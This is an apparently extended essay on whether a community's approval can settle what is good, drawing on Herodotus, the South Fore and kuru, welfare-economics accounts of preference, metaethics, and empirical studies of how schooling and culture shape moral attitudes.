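# Whose Values Should a Normative Standard Reflect? Cultural Conditioning, Relativism and the Limits of Majority Preference

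## The question and the three roles a community's preferences can play

People often judge a law, custom or institution by asking whether the community living under it approves. Philosophers, economists and political theorists have long disagreed about how much this approval can establish. One reason for doubt is that family, schooling, peers and institutions shape what people want and what shocks them, a process called cultural conditioning. If a different upbringing would have led people to approve of different things, it is hard to see how their approval alone could determine what is good.

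The classic illustration comes from the Greek historian Herodotus (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920). Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court what he would have to pay them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They answered that no price would do. He then summoned some Indians, the Callatiae, who ate their parents, and asked them, while the Greeks listened through interpreters, what would make them willing to burn their dead fathers instead. They cried out that he should not speak of such a thing. Herodotus tells the story to support his claim that if all nations could choose among all customs, each would look them over and put its own first. He agrees with the poet Pindar that custom is "lord of all".

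This is weak evidence, because it is an anecdote about two groups and nobody in it grows up in the other group's home, which would be the most useful case. Still, approval fairly clearly goes with upbringing, both sides feel it very strongly, and the Greeks' certainty does not help in deciding against the Callatiae. Herodotus draws a modest lesson, that only a madman would mock other people's rites, as the Persian king Cambyses had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists him among the apparent early relativists, who take moral judgments to be true or justified only relative to a group's standards. The story does not require that reading, since one can respect a custom without thinking it as good as every other.

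### Preference, value, intuition and interest

A normative standard is a rule or measure for judging actions, institutions or systems as good or bad, right or wrong. One candidate is "whatever the community wants", but "wants" can mean several things. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether stated or shown in choice. A value is a more general conviction about what deserves honour or protection, and one value can underlie many preferences. A moral intuition is a judgment of right or wrong made without conscious reasoning, like the one the Callatiae expressed in their outcry. An interest is something that makes a person's life go better, whether or not the person wants it.

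These roles usually coincide, so nobody needs to distinguish them. They diverged among the South Fore of Papua New Guinea, who ate their dead until the middle of the twentieth century, as *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2008) describes. The preference was explicit, since dying people normally said what should happen to their bodies, and eating was by far the most common method. The values behind it were love for the dead, protection of the family, and concern that the dead person's souls should reach the land of the ancestors. The Fore thought it much better for a body to be eaten by people who loved the dead person than by worms in the ground or maggots in the open. Their sense of what was disrespectful was just as definite, and the women cut up the body over leaves and cloth so that no scrap would fall on the ground.

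But the practice harmed their interests, because it transmitted kuru, a fatal brain disease that lasts about a year on average. Alpers (2008), in *The epidemiology of kuru*, puts the deaths from 1957 to 1961 at roughly 1,000, in a region of some 40,000 people. Women and children did nearly all the eating. In the first three years of records, adult women made up 60 percent of the cases and adult men 2 percent.

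A Greek mourner would have recognised most of the Fore's values, despite ranking the funerals the other way round, so it would be too quick to say that those values were wrong. The custom was not dangerous in itself either. Alpers points out that many communities elsewhere ate their dead without harm. The generally accepted explanation is that one person developed a brain disease of this type spontaneously, as about one person in a million does each year anywhere, and that the funeral meal then passed it on. The custom therefore went from harmless to lethal while the Fore's approval of it stayed the same.

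Outsiders' disapproval was no better informed. The Australian administration banned eating the dead as one of its first acts of control in the area, before research on kuru had begun. Researchers worked out the route of transmission only in 1967, so the ban saved lives by luck. According to *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru*, some neighbouring groups to the north came to see kuru as contagious and the practice as dangerous, and their own decision against it did more to reduce transmission there than the government's orders.

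People's preferences can differ from their interests even in ordinary cases. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons: people do not always aim at their own benefit, and when they do, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. H. N. Fowler, 1921), Socrates discusses people who hold that whatever a city thinks just is just for that city, for as long as it thinks so. He observes that even they would not dare to make the same claim about advantage. A city can be wrong in believing that a law it passes will be beneficial.

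That concession leaves open the harder half of the question, which is whether a community can be mistaken about what is right. Kuru shows only that a community can be mistaken about what is good for its members, and the people Socrates describes do not give way on what is right.

### Criterion, evidence and procedure

Suppose a village approves of its funeral custom, and someone asks why its approval should matter. There are at least three answers, and many arguments about preferences go wrong because people shift from one to another.

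The most ambitious answer is that approval makes the custom good. Preferences are then the criterion of the good, so the village cannot be wrong about a custom it approves of. A more cautious villager might treat approval as evidence. People who have lived with a custom for generations probably know something about it, so their liking it is a sign that it serves them well, though other signs could outweigh it. Or the village might treat approval as a procedure. It has to have some custom, its members disagree, and counting their preferences is a fair way to decide, whether or not the winning custom is the best one.

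The view that preferences are the criterion has serious defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes that person's welfare, rather than merely being evidence of it. Much of the view's appeal is that no priest, official or economist can overrule people about their own lives in the name of a good they do not care about. Requiring the preferences to be informed also lets the theory give the right answer in the kuru example, because a South Fore woman who knew how the disease spread would presumably have wanted a different funeral. It is less clear how information would help with the Greeks and the Callatiae, who do not seem to be missing a fact.

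Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, takes the evidential view. Satisfying preferences does not by itself contribute to welfare, on this account, but preferences can still indicate what does. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three conditions under which Hausman would accept a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser:

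- the person has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives;
- the person is a competent judge of what is conducive to his or her own well-being;
- the choice aims at that well-being.

Hersch's example is a glass of water laced with arsenic. Someone who does not know what arsenic is may drink it, and an observer cannot infer from that choice what is good for the drinker. Someone else may drink it knowingly, because a death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Her beliefs are true and her judgment is sound, but she is not aiming at her own well-being. The South Fore arguably were neither well informed nor aiming at their own well-being, since they did not know about the transmission and were acting largely for the dead.

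Hausman argues that an observer can tell when the conditions hold by relying on commonplaces about well-being, such as that illness diminishes it, without a full theory. Hersch objects that the same commonplaces also support other measures, such as life expectancy and surveys of life satisfaction, and that nothing in Hausman's account favours people's choices where those measures disagree with them. The objection seems right, but it shows only that preferences are one kind of evidence among several. More important here, Hausman grants at the outset that nobody can treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people without some independent notion of what is good for them. Anyone who uses preferences as evidence is therefore no longer using them as the only standard.

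The procedural answer needs no such notion. Hersch mentions that a government which owes its office to the people may have reason to enact their will, whether or not doing so improves their lives. He connects this with the idea that satisfying preferences is good in itself, but a democrat needs only legitimacy, which gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even if they think it mistaken. That qualification would make little sense if the vote were also the criterion of what is good.

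The argument from cultural conditioning is an argument against using preferences as a criterion. It may also weaken their value as evidence, but how much depends on what shaped the preferences and what they are supposed to indicate. Whether counting them is fair is a separate question, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think the village should vote.

### The argument in outline

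The argument has four premises.

1. People's wants and moral intuitions are largely products of upbringing and culture.
2. Had the same people grown up elsewhere, the same kinds of process would have instilled different wants and intuitions in them.
3. If the only test of such a process is the set of wants and intuitions it instilled, the test cannot show that they were good ones to instil.
4. Adding more people whom the same process formed does not repair the test.

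If all four hold, a community's approval cannot by itself settle what is good.

Most of this is already in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill traces people's opinions about praise and blame to the many causes that influence their wishes about other people's conduct. He argues that an opinion about conduct with no reasons behind it counts only as one person's preference, and if the sole reason is that others feel the same, it is still "only many people's liking instead of one". His discussion of collective authority includes the counterfactual premise that the causes which make someone a Churchman in London would have made the same person a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Mill objects only to treating approval as a substitute for reasons, so his objection does not apply to a widely shared opinion that has good reasons behind it.

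The second premise does not follow from the first, because what people learn from their own culture may also be taught in every other. Children learn arithmetic entirely from other people, yet a child who moved from London to Peking would learn the same sums. The argument depends on values varying between cultures, with no sign that the variation reflects what is actually good. How much they vary is an empirical question, and the word "largely" in the first premise needs evidence too.

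The premise about testing is central to the argument, but it does not imply that the Greeks were wrong to cremate their fathers. A process that nobody has checked may still have produced good results, just as a ruler compared only with itself may happen to be accurate. The fourth premise extends this point to the number of people who agree, since a thousand rulers from one mould will match one another whether or not the mould was accurate.

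Upbringing also shapes the critics of a community's values. If it disqualified every judgment it produced, it would disqualify theirs too, and the argument from cultural conditioning would defeat itself. Critics can therefore object only to using approval as the sole test, and they need to explain how else people can examine a judgment.

The comparison with a ruler obscures a second difficulty, because a ruler measures a length that exists independently of it. The third premise concerns what approval can show about value, but the criterion view holds that approval makes things good. A defender of that view can reply that there was never any independent value for approval to show. Whether the reply works depends on what kind of thing value is.

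### Realism, anti-realism and constructivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that about 62 percent of the philosophers who answered in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned toward realism, though by the fourth premise a headcount of people with similar training should not carry much weight.

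Moral anti-realism denies that moral facts exist objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three forms. Noncognitivism holds that moral judgments do not aim at truth, error theory that they aim at it but are never true, and non-objectivism that they are sometimes true but that what makes them true depends on us. The entry's example of a fact that depends on us is a diamond's price. Everyone could be wrong about whether the stone is carbon, but if everyone thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be.

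Constructivism holds that value depends on what follows from a valuer's standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) use the philosopher Sharon Street's formulation, in which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, roughly the standpoint of someone who already values things. Philosophers dispute whether this is a kind of anti-realism or, as John Rawls thought, an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. They also dispute how much follows from the standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts Kantian constructivists, who think that the requirements of reason commit every agent to the same basic morality, with Humean ones such as Street, who think that what follows depends on the values each person starts with. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued other people's suffering would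 have reason to cause it.

The argument from conditioning affects realists and non-objectivists differently. Realists who think moral facts are independent of opinion will readily agree that approval is not the criterion. But if upbringing would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not there were any moral facts, it is unclear what justifies the realists' own beliefs. A non-objectivist who thinks that value works like the price of a diamond can accept the first two premises and dismiss the third, because on that view there is nothing for a community to be wrong about when it approves of something. This is the most defensible form of the criterion view, and facts about upbringing alone will not refute it.

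Constructivists fall in between. On the Kantian version, a whole community can be wrong, because its customs may conflict with what its members' own reason requires. On Street's version, what counts as a reason for someone depends on her standpoint, much of which comes from her upbringing. Discovering that her values came from Athens does not by itself give her a reason to doubt them. She would also have to find that they conflict with one another or rest on a factual mistake, as the South Fore preference did.

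## How upbringing and schooling shape moral intuitions and wants

Two premises of the argument from conditioning are empirical: that upbringing largely produces people's wants and intuitions, and that the same people would have developed different ones had they grown up elsewhere. Researchers can't raise the same child twice, so they have studied cases where the teaching changed and the children stayed much the same, and they have compared adults across countries. Economists have also modelled the process. This section starts with their model because it shows how little it takes for a value to spread.

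### How a value spreads from one generation to the next

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model how views pass to children in a divided population, such as a village where 30 percent of families think the dead should be cremated and 70 percent think they should be buried. Each family has one parent and one child, and the child starts with no view. The parent succeeds in passing on the family's view with probability d. If the parent fails, the child copies a role model picked at random from society at large, such as a teacher or a peer.

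Write q for the share of people who hold view i. A child whose parent holds i can pick it up at home, or can miss it at home and then meet a role model who holds it. The chance of ending up with i is therefore

dᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)q.

A child whose parent holds the rival view j ends up with i only if the parent fails and the role model happens to hold i, which has probability (1 − dⱼ)q. Averaging over all the families, the share of people who hold i changes in one generation by

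q(1 − q)(dᵢ − dⱼ).

Suppose that parents who favour cremation succeed in passing on that preference half the time (dᵢ = 0.5), and parents who favour burial succeed a fifth of the time (dⱼ = 0.2). If 30% of the population favours cremation (q = 0.3), a child from a cremating family has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 chance of favouring it, and a child from a burying family has a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance. The next generation's share is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.363. The shorter formula gives the same rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063. If the success rates hold, the share reaches 0.43 among the grandchildren and just over half among the great-grandchildren, making cremation the majority preference.

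The outcome depends on how many people already hold a view and how well they train their children, not on whether the view is true or which funeral is better.

Ethnic and religious traits are very resilient across generations, whereas fixed success rates would mean that the view with the higher rate eventually takes over completely. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, say this resilience has motivated much of this research. They explain it by arguing that parents choose how hard to try to pass on their views. They assume "imperfect empathy": parents care about their children but judge the children's future choices by their own preferences, so they want children who share their view. Parents in a small minority have more reason to try hard than parents in a large majority, whose children will probably pick up the family's view from the neighbours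 anyway.

Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a simple version in which a parent's effort to pass on a view equals the share of people who don't hold it, multiplied by how much the parent would mind a child taking the other view. If this second number is 0.6 for parents who favor cremation and 0.3 for parents who favor burial, the village settles at two thirds cremation from almost any starting mix. There, both groups make the same effort (1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2), so neither view gains. Both views survive, and their long-run shares depend on how much each group of parents would mind.

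This can work against moderate opinions. Bisin and Verdier describe an extension by Wu and Zhang with two opposed ideologies and a centre. If parents at each extreme mind a child moving to the opposite extreme at least twice as much as a move to the centre, the moderates die out. This happens because moderate parents have less to fear from a child moving to either side, so they put less effort into passing on their views.

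Merit could still affect how values spread through the success rate d, which Bisin and Verdier allow to depend on what a trait brings its holders. Parents presumably find it easier to pass on correct sums than wrong ones, for example, because wrong sums cause trouble at the market. But in this model, a value's popularity is a sign of quality only if something connects quality to d, and for funerals it is hard to say what that would be.

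The model also leaves out any dispositions children are born with, changes of mind in adulthood, and governments that decide what all the role models say.

### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, the German government built racial teaching into the whole school curriculum. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes an arithmetic exercise that gave pupils the population of the Reich and the number of Jews in it, and asked for the percentage of "aliens". Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

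In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined whether the effects of Nazi indoctrination persisted half a century later. They used the 1996 and 2006 German General Social Survey, with about 5,300 respondents of German parentage in 264 towns and cities. Respondents answered three questions on whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Voigtländer and Voth classed people as committed anti-Semites if they scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on all three.

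About 3 percent of Germans born after 1950 met that definition, compared with close to 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. After Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for education, sex, town size and other characteristics, the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points more likely to qualify than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6 percent. A general decline in prejudice from older to younger people does not explain this, because the 1930s group also had more than double the rate of people born in the decade before. When they compared the 1930s group only with others born before 1950, the gap was still 3.9 points.

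People born in the 1920s had the same teachers, and their average attitudes were also more hostile than other Germans'. The women among them included more committed anti-Semites, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the male extremists had died, because young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. In support, they find that fewer men of that age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity before and during the Nazi years. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

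Nazi schooling worked much better in some places than in others. The gap between the 1930s group and other Germans was widest where parties with anti-Jewish programmes had done well in the elections of 1890 to 1912, before the Nazi party existed. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head made no difference to the size of the gap.

Voigtländer and Voth infer from this that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of the effect, and that radio and film added little. This inference is weaker than the rest of the study because schooling changed everywhere at once, which left no unaffected region for comparison. They attribute the effect to schools mainly by ruling out the alternatives they could measure. People born in the 1930s also grew up with bombing, defeat and occupation, and comparing birth years cannot separate the effects of those experiences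 from the effects of schooling. The link with pre-1914 voting makes the war a less likely explanation, since it is not obvious why bombing would have produced anti-Semites mainly in towns that had voted for anti-Semites two generations earlier.

Still, this is about as close as historical evidence gets to the comparison missing from Herodotus' story. The Germans in the survey lived in the same towns but were born at different times, and that difference was enough to change how many of them held an extreme moral view for the rest of their lives. The effect also seems to have outlasted the schools. In towns where the 1930s group included especially many extremists, Voigtländer and Voth find more anti-Semitism even among people born after 1975 than the old voting records would predict. The transmission model implies this result, because the pupils of the 1930s became the next generation's parents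 and role models.

A totalitarian state with full control of the schools shifted average attitudes toward Jews noticeably but left most of the ordinary variation between people in place. Nine in ten people from the most heavily indoctrinated age group did not qualify as committed anti-Semites, although the definition is strict. Across all seven survey questions about Jews, their answers averaged 0.35 points more hostile on the seven-point scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. One standard deviation is a little less than the typical difference between two people picked at random. Some of the variation between people probably came from home. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who recalled that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few parents were.

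### A change of textbooks in China

China's textbook reform was a much milder intervention and allows a cleaner test. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new high school textbooks, one group of provinces at a time. The first students to get the new books in each province studied entirely different politics textbooks from those who had entered high school a year earlier, while students of the same ages in provinces that had not switched saw no change. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured how attitudes changed from one year's intake to the next in provinces that switched, and subtracted the change over the same years in provinces that did not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of national trends.

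Unusually, the Chinese government had stated in writing that it wanted students to trust that the state follows the law, value a Chinese form of democracy under party leadership, be wary of unregulated markets, feel part of a nation of many ethnic groups, and care about the environment. The textbooks changed to match these aims, and the word "election", which appeared twice in the old politics textbooks, appeared 120 times in the new ones.

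Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Those who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and less effective, and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of letting ordinary people decide political questions. Most of these shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

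The persuasion rate, another measure of the effect's size, is the percentage of people without the intended view who come to hold it because of the message. The median rate across all questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter had rates above 20 percent. For comparison, Cantoni and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 to 8 percent for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

The reform failed on other goals, even though the state wrote the books and set the examination. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity moved slightly in the intended direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Concern for the environment fell instead of rising, but this change was not statistically significant either. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also valued.

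The new textbooks affected students' behaviour less clearly than their attitudes. Students who had used them were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. They were not significantly more likely to vote, plan to vote, join political organisations or work with students from ethnic minorities. This may be partly because they lacked opportunities, since the youngest students had arrived in Beijing after its last local election. In a separate survey, Chinese adults who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. Cantoni and colleagues estimate from this survey that the new books might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. Their estimate depends on trust produced by a textbook affecting behaviour in the same way as trust from any other source, which nobody has tested.

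Several details suggest that the students were not just repeating what they had learned to write in examinations. No examination had asked them how far they trusted the police, and their answers covered the whole scale. On trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 out of 5 under both sets of books, but the proportion answering 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points under the new ones. Trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting or more agreeable. Some students may still have been cautious about criticising the government in a survey, but this could explain the change only if students a year apart in school differed in how cautious they were.

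The sample is a more serious limitation. Everyone in it was a student at Peking University, one of China's most selective, and only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. A later survey on paper of 347 students who had not responded online produced effects in the same direction for 8 of 12 groups of questions, but quite different results on political behaviour and the wisdom of ordinary people. The effect could look larger in this sample than it was elsewhere because Peking University students are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, or smaller because they have a reputation for being liberal and critical.

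A further complication in using the study as evidence of conditioning is that the new books contained facts as well as ideology. Students who had used them knew more about China's village and local elections. Someone who thinks a country more democratic after learning that it holds elections has responded to evidence, even though the government chose which evidence to supply. Cantoni and colleagues cannot say how much of the shift came from information and how much from persuasion, and the difference matters in deciding whether such an origin discredits the belief.

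### What college does to young adults

The Chinese students were teenagers when they read those textbooks, and a common view in psychology is that moral attitudes have largely settled by that age. In *College and the "Culture War"*, Broćić and Miles (2021) tested that view with data from the National Study of Youth and Religion. The study first interviewed 3,370 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2002 and 2003, then followed up with them three times, the last when they were 23 to 29.

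Broćić and Miles separated attitudes that people often treat as the same. Respondents answered one question about whether morals are relative, with no definite rights and wrongs for everybody, and another about whether people should adjust their views of right and wrong as the world changes. A longer questionnaire measured concern for others, meaning care and fairness, and for social order, meaning loyalty, authority and purity.

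The largest changes occurred among students of the humanities, arts and social sciences. Compared with similar people who never went to college, those with a bachelor's degree in these fields scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on concern for social order, and those who went on to graduate study scored 0.42 lower. They were more willing to say that morality should change with society, but less likely, by about 0.2 standard deviations, to call morals relative. Conservative critics of universities had long feared the opposite effect on relativism. These graduates seem to have become more confident that moral questions have right answers while moving away from the traditional answers.

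Concern for others hardly varied with education. More years of schooling didn't push everyone the same way, either. Business and education graduates valued social order about as much as people who had never enrolled, and science graduates fell in between. If the change came from learning to think harder in general, it should depend less on the subject. Broćić and Miles think this pattern suggests that each field teaches its own norms. They are less sure what caused the drop in relativism, which was more general.

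A teenager who was one standard deviation more religious grew up to score 0.17 higher on concern for social order, half the size of the effect of a humanities or social science degree. The fall in concern for social order also varied with family background. It reached 0.58 among students from moderate families but was too small to distinguish from chance among those from conservative families. Concern fell in both groups, however, so a larger sample might have found an effect in conservative families as well.

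This is weaker evidence of causation than the Chinese study. Nobody assigned the students to college or to a subject, and people who already cared little for authority may have preferred sociology to accounting. Broćić and Miles measured answers to the two questions about relativism and change repeatedly, so they could check for stable differences between people, and they found little sign that these had biased the results. But they measured concern for others and for social order only in the last round, so there they could control only for what they knew about the teenagers at the start, such as religiosity, parents' politics, school grades and attitudes to premarital sex. Differences between the people who chose each subject are therefore hardest to rule out as an explanation for their largest effect.

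### What varies between countries and what does not

All the studies discussed so far compare people within one country, who share a language, a legal system and much of their early upbringing. Comparisons between countries capture much larger differences in upbringing. Because countries also differ in many other ways, researchers can describe how judgments vary between them but can rarely say why.

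Much of this work uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander flips a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People are usually more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. Awad and colleagues (2020) presented both dilemmas and a third variant to people in 42 countries. Jiang and Harvey (2025) report in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* that people in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but that acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. A similar study in 45 countries had broadly the same results.

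Awad and colleagues suggest that the common ranking comes from basic features of human thinking, and the varying levels from culture. Jiang and Harvey remark that Awad's team offers no evidence for the first claim. A shared ranking could equally come from something common to all upbringings, since parents everywhere presumably teach children not to push people. Because the ranking is universal, it is unlikely to be a local custom, but people may still have to learn it.

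Jiang and Harvey's own experiments suggest how culture might affect the levels. They asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in each dilemma, and how many people out of 100 would find acting morally acceptable. Both groups preferred the switch to the push, and both rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the share of people they thought would approve. Whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them made no difference in either group. The Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch, and the gap between what they would do and what they thought others would accept was wider. Jiang and Harvey conclude that expected disapproval influenced this group more. If so, the countries differ partly in how much people defer to their community's opinion, and a survey of moral views would pick up some of that deference along with people's own convictions.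 However, the English sample had only 94 people, and the dilemmas were hypothetical.

In one study, Chinese and American adults disapproved of the same everyday wrongs but differed over whom to excuse. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked 301 Chinese and 273 American adults to rate 24 offences, such as causing emotional harm without apologising or interrupting an important meeting, committed by the participant's parent, superior, colleague or a salesperson. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, and the Americans judged parents more harshly. Who had committed the offence made more difference overall to the Chinese. But the Americans were on average 44 years old and the Chinese 28, and people of those ages may well see their parents and bosses differently in any country.

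Such contrasts between two countries make culture look very important, partly because researchers choose countries they expect to differ. A wider sample gives a better idea of how much culture matters. Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2024), in *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, collected judgments from about 6,000 university students in 41 places. The students rated how wrong it was, for instance, for a boy to put a thumbtack on another student's chair or for a teenage girl to ignore her parents' curfew. Differences between countries accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in how harshly the students judged, and closer to 20 percent for offences against loyalty, authority and purity. The rest was variation among students in the same country.

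The 13 percent covers only differences between countries, not the whole influence of culture on morality. Families, churches, schools and friends differ enormously within a country, so upbringing may also account for much of the remaining 87 percent. Some of that 87 percent is temperament, and some is noise in the answers. The 13 percent would be an underestimate if university students resemble one another across borders more than their compatriots do. The figure does rule out the idea, common in discussions of relativism, that all members of a society approve of the same things.

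Kirkland and colleagues mainly studied whether economic inequality makes people more moralistic. Students in more unequal countries judged everyday offences more harshly. In a separate analysis of American Twitter posts from 2012 to 2020, the researchers also found more moral language in more unequal cities. An increase of 0.1 in the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, went with 6.5 percent more moral words, and inequality in one year predicted moral language in the next. They propose that inequality makes society seem to be falling apart, and that people moralise to restore control. The evidence for that mechanism is thin. But if they are even partly right, surroundings can produce a moral attitude that nobody teaches, and people could develop a sharper sense of outrage just by living in an unequal city.

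The strongest evidence that cultures share some moral content comes from ethnography. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess. The judgments they found were almost always favourable, in every region of the world.

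The agreement is extensive but very general. Praising both help for kin and help for one's group gives no guidance to an official who has to choose between a cousin and a better-qualified stranger. Two societies can both respect possession and disagree about whether a person can own land or other people. The Greeks and the Callatiae would have agreed that one should honour one's dead father, though their customs for doing so differed. The agreement covers values but leaves largely open how to rank them and which customs express them, and most actual disputes are about those questions.

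### How far adults revise what they were taught

The German survey shows that some early indoctrination lasts for life, and it is often taken as proof that indoctrination generally does. But nobody asked the same people the same questions in 1945, so the survey can't show how many started out as committed anti-Semites and later changed their minds. The 10 percent are those who never did, or who adopted the view afterwards, and the results would look the same even if revision had been very common.

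Direct evidence on how contact with another culture affects adults' moral judgments is poor. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* (Jiao, Yang and Xu, 2025) reports that 43 Chinese students, questioned before and after two-week visits abroad, came back more lenient about acts such as cheating in a test. But the paper gives the same average score, 8.03, before and after the visits, which is hard to reconcile with a significant change. In a separate sample of 139 adults, people who had more personal contact with foreigners judged wrongdoing somewhat less harshly (a correlation of −0.23), while watching foreign films or reading foreign news made no difference. However, lenient people may be more likely to make foreign friends, and more leniency about cheating is not obviously an improvement.

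The American college study is better evidence that attitudes can still change in people's twenties, but it is less clear that the change counts as revision. A student who drops a belief in obedience after reading the arguments has revised it. Another may drop it because everyone in the department has, which fits the transmission model, with professors and classmates as the role models. Both students would give the same answers to the questionnaire. The differences between fields of study suggest a fair amount of copying, since business students also have access to arguments about authority.

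Sometimes it is clear why people turn against a custom. The northern neighbours of the South Fore, for example, turned against eating the dead because of the disease kuru. Their upbringing left them able to notice the harm and care about it. If anything it helped, because the concern for relatives they had learned at home made the disease a reason to reject the custom.

This evidence doesn't give a single percentage for "largely" in the first premise. The measured effects of schooling run from about 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, but the effect of upbringing as a whole must be larger, because each study varied only one influence, usually late in childhood or after it, among people whose upbringing was otherwise much alike. The premise is best supported for how harshly people judge, whom they excuse, what they think of authority and outsiders, and which customs they find decent. It is doubtful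 for the disapproval of direct harm and the approval of cooperation, which are found nearly everywhere and which American colleges, at least, don't seem to change. The second premise needs the same restriction. A child who moved from Athens to the Callatiae would probably have learned to be horrified by cremation, but would probably still have thought it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge.

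## Whether a cultural origin discredits a moral belief

Suppose an Athenian accepts that he would have found cremation horrifying if he had grown up among the Callatiae. He still has to decide how much to trust his horror at eating the dead. An argument that he should trust it less because of how he acquired it is a genealogical, or debunking, argument.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen was in a similar position. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. As Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences*, he later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. Analytic statements are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), while the truth of synthetic ones depends on how the world is. Philosophers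 who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. So in some sense Cohen believed in it because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. This disturbed him, and he had the same worry about political and religious convictions, including the Marxism he grew up with.

In *But I Could Be Wrong*, Sher (2001) argues that two facts together seriously challenge the authority of anyone's moral judgments. People hold incompatible moral beliefs, and almost anyone would have different ones if they had been brought up differently enough. Factual beliefs are mostly safer. A person from a society that blames disease on spirits will believe in the spirits, but someone who knows about microbes can see why her own background put her in a better position to judge. When thoughtful people weigh the same evidence differently, as they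 do about why poverty passes from one generation to the next, Sher recommends diffidence on both sides. Most moral disputes look more like the dispute about poverty than the one about disease.

### How an origin can bear on truth

A common objection is that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its source instead of by the reasons for it. On this view, Cohen's choice of university had no bearing on whether his arguments for the distinction were good. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin roughly agreed. He thought that people whose upbringing happened to incline them towards a well-supported belief could attribute this to luck and keep the belief.

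The objection is right that a belief's origin cannot show it to be false. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, distinguish proving a view wrong, as failed predictions do for astrology, from showing that people hold it for bad reasons and so should suspend judgement. Genealogical arguments can only do the second, but this still matters. In Vavova's example, someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis is not a fact about Maine, but it would be absurd for her to remain sure.

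A belief first held for bad reasons can also become reasonable later. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, imagines a woman who believes out of wishful thinking that someone is innocent of a terrible crime, and who later acquires excellent evidence of that person's innocence. It seems fine for her to hold the belief now. But the influence behind a belief often affects how people judge later evidence as well. An Athenian who has since thought of arguments for cremation should wonder whether he would have found them convincing if he had been raised in India.

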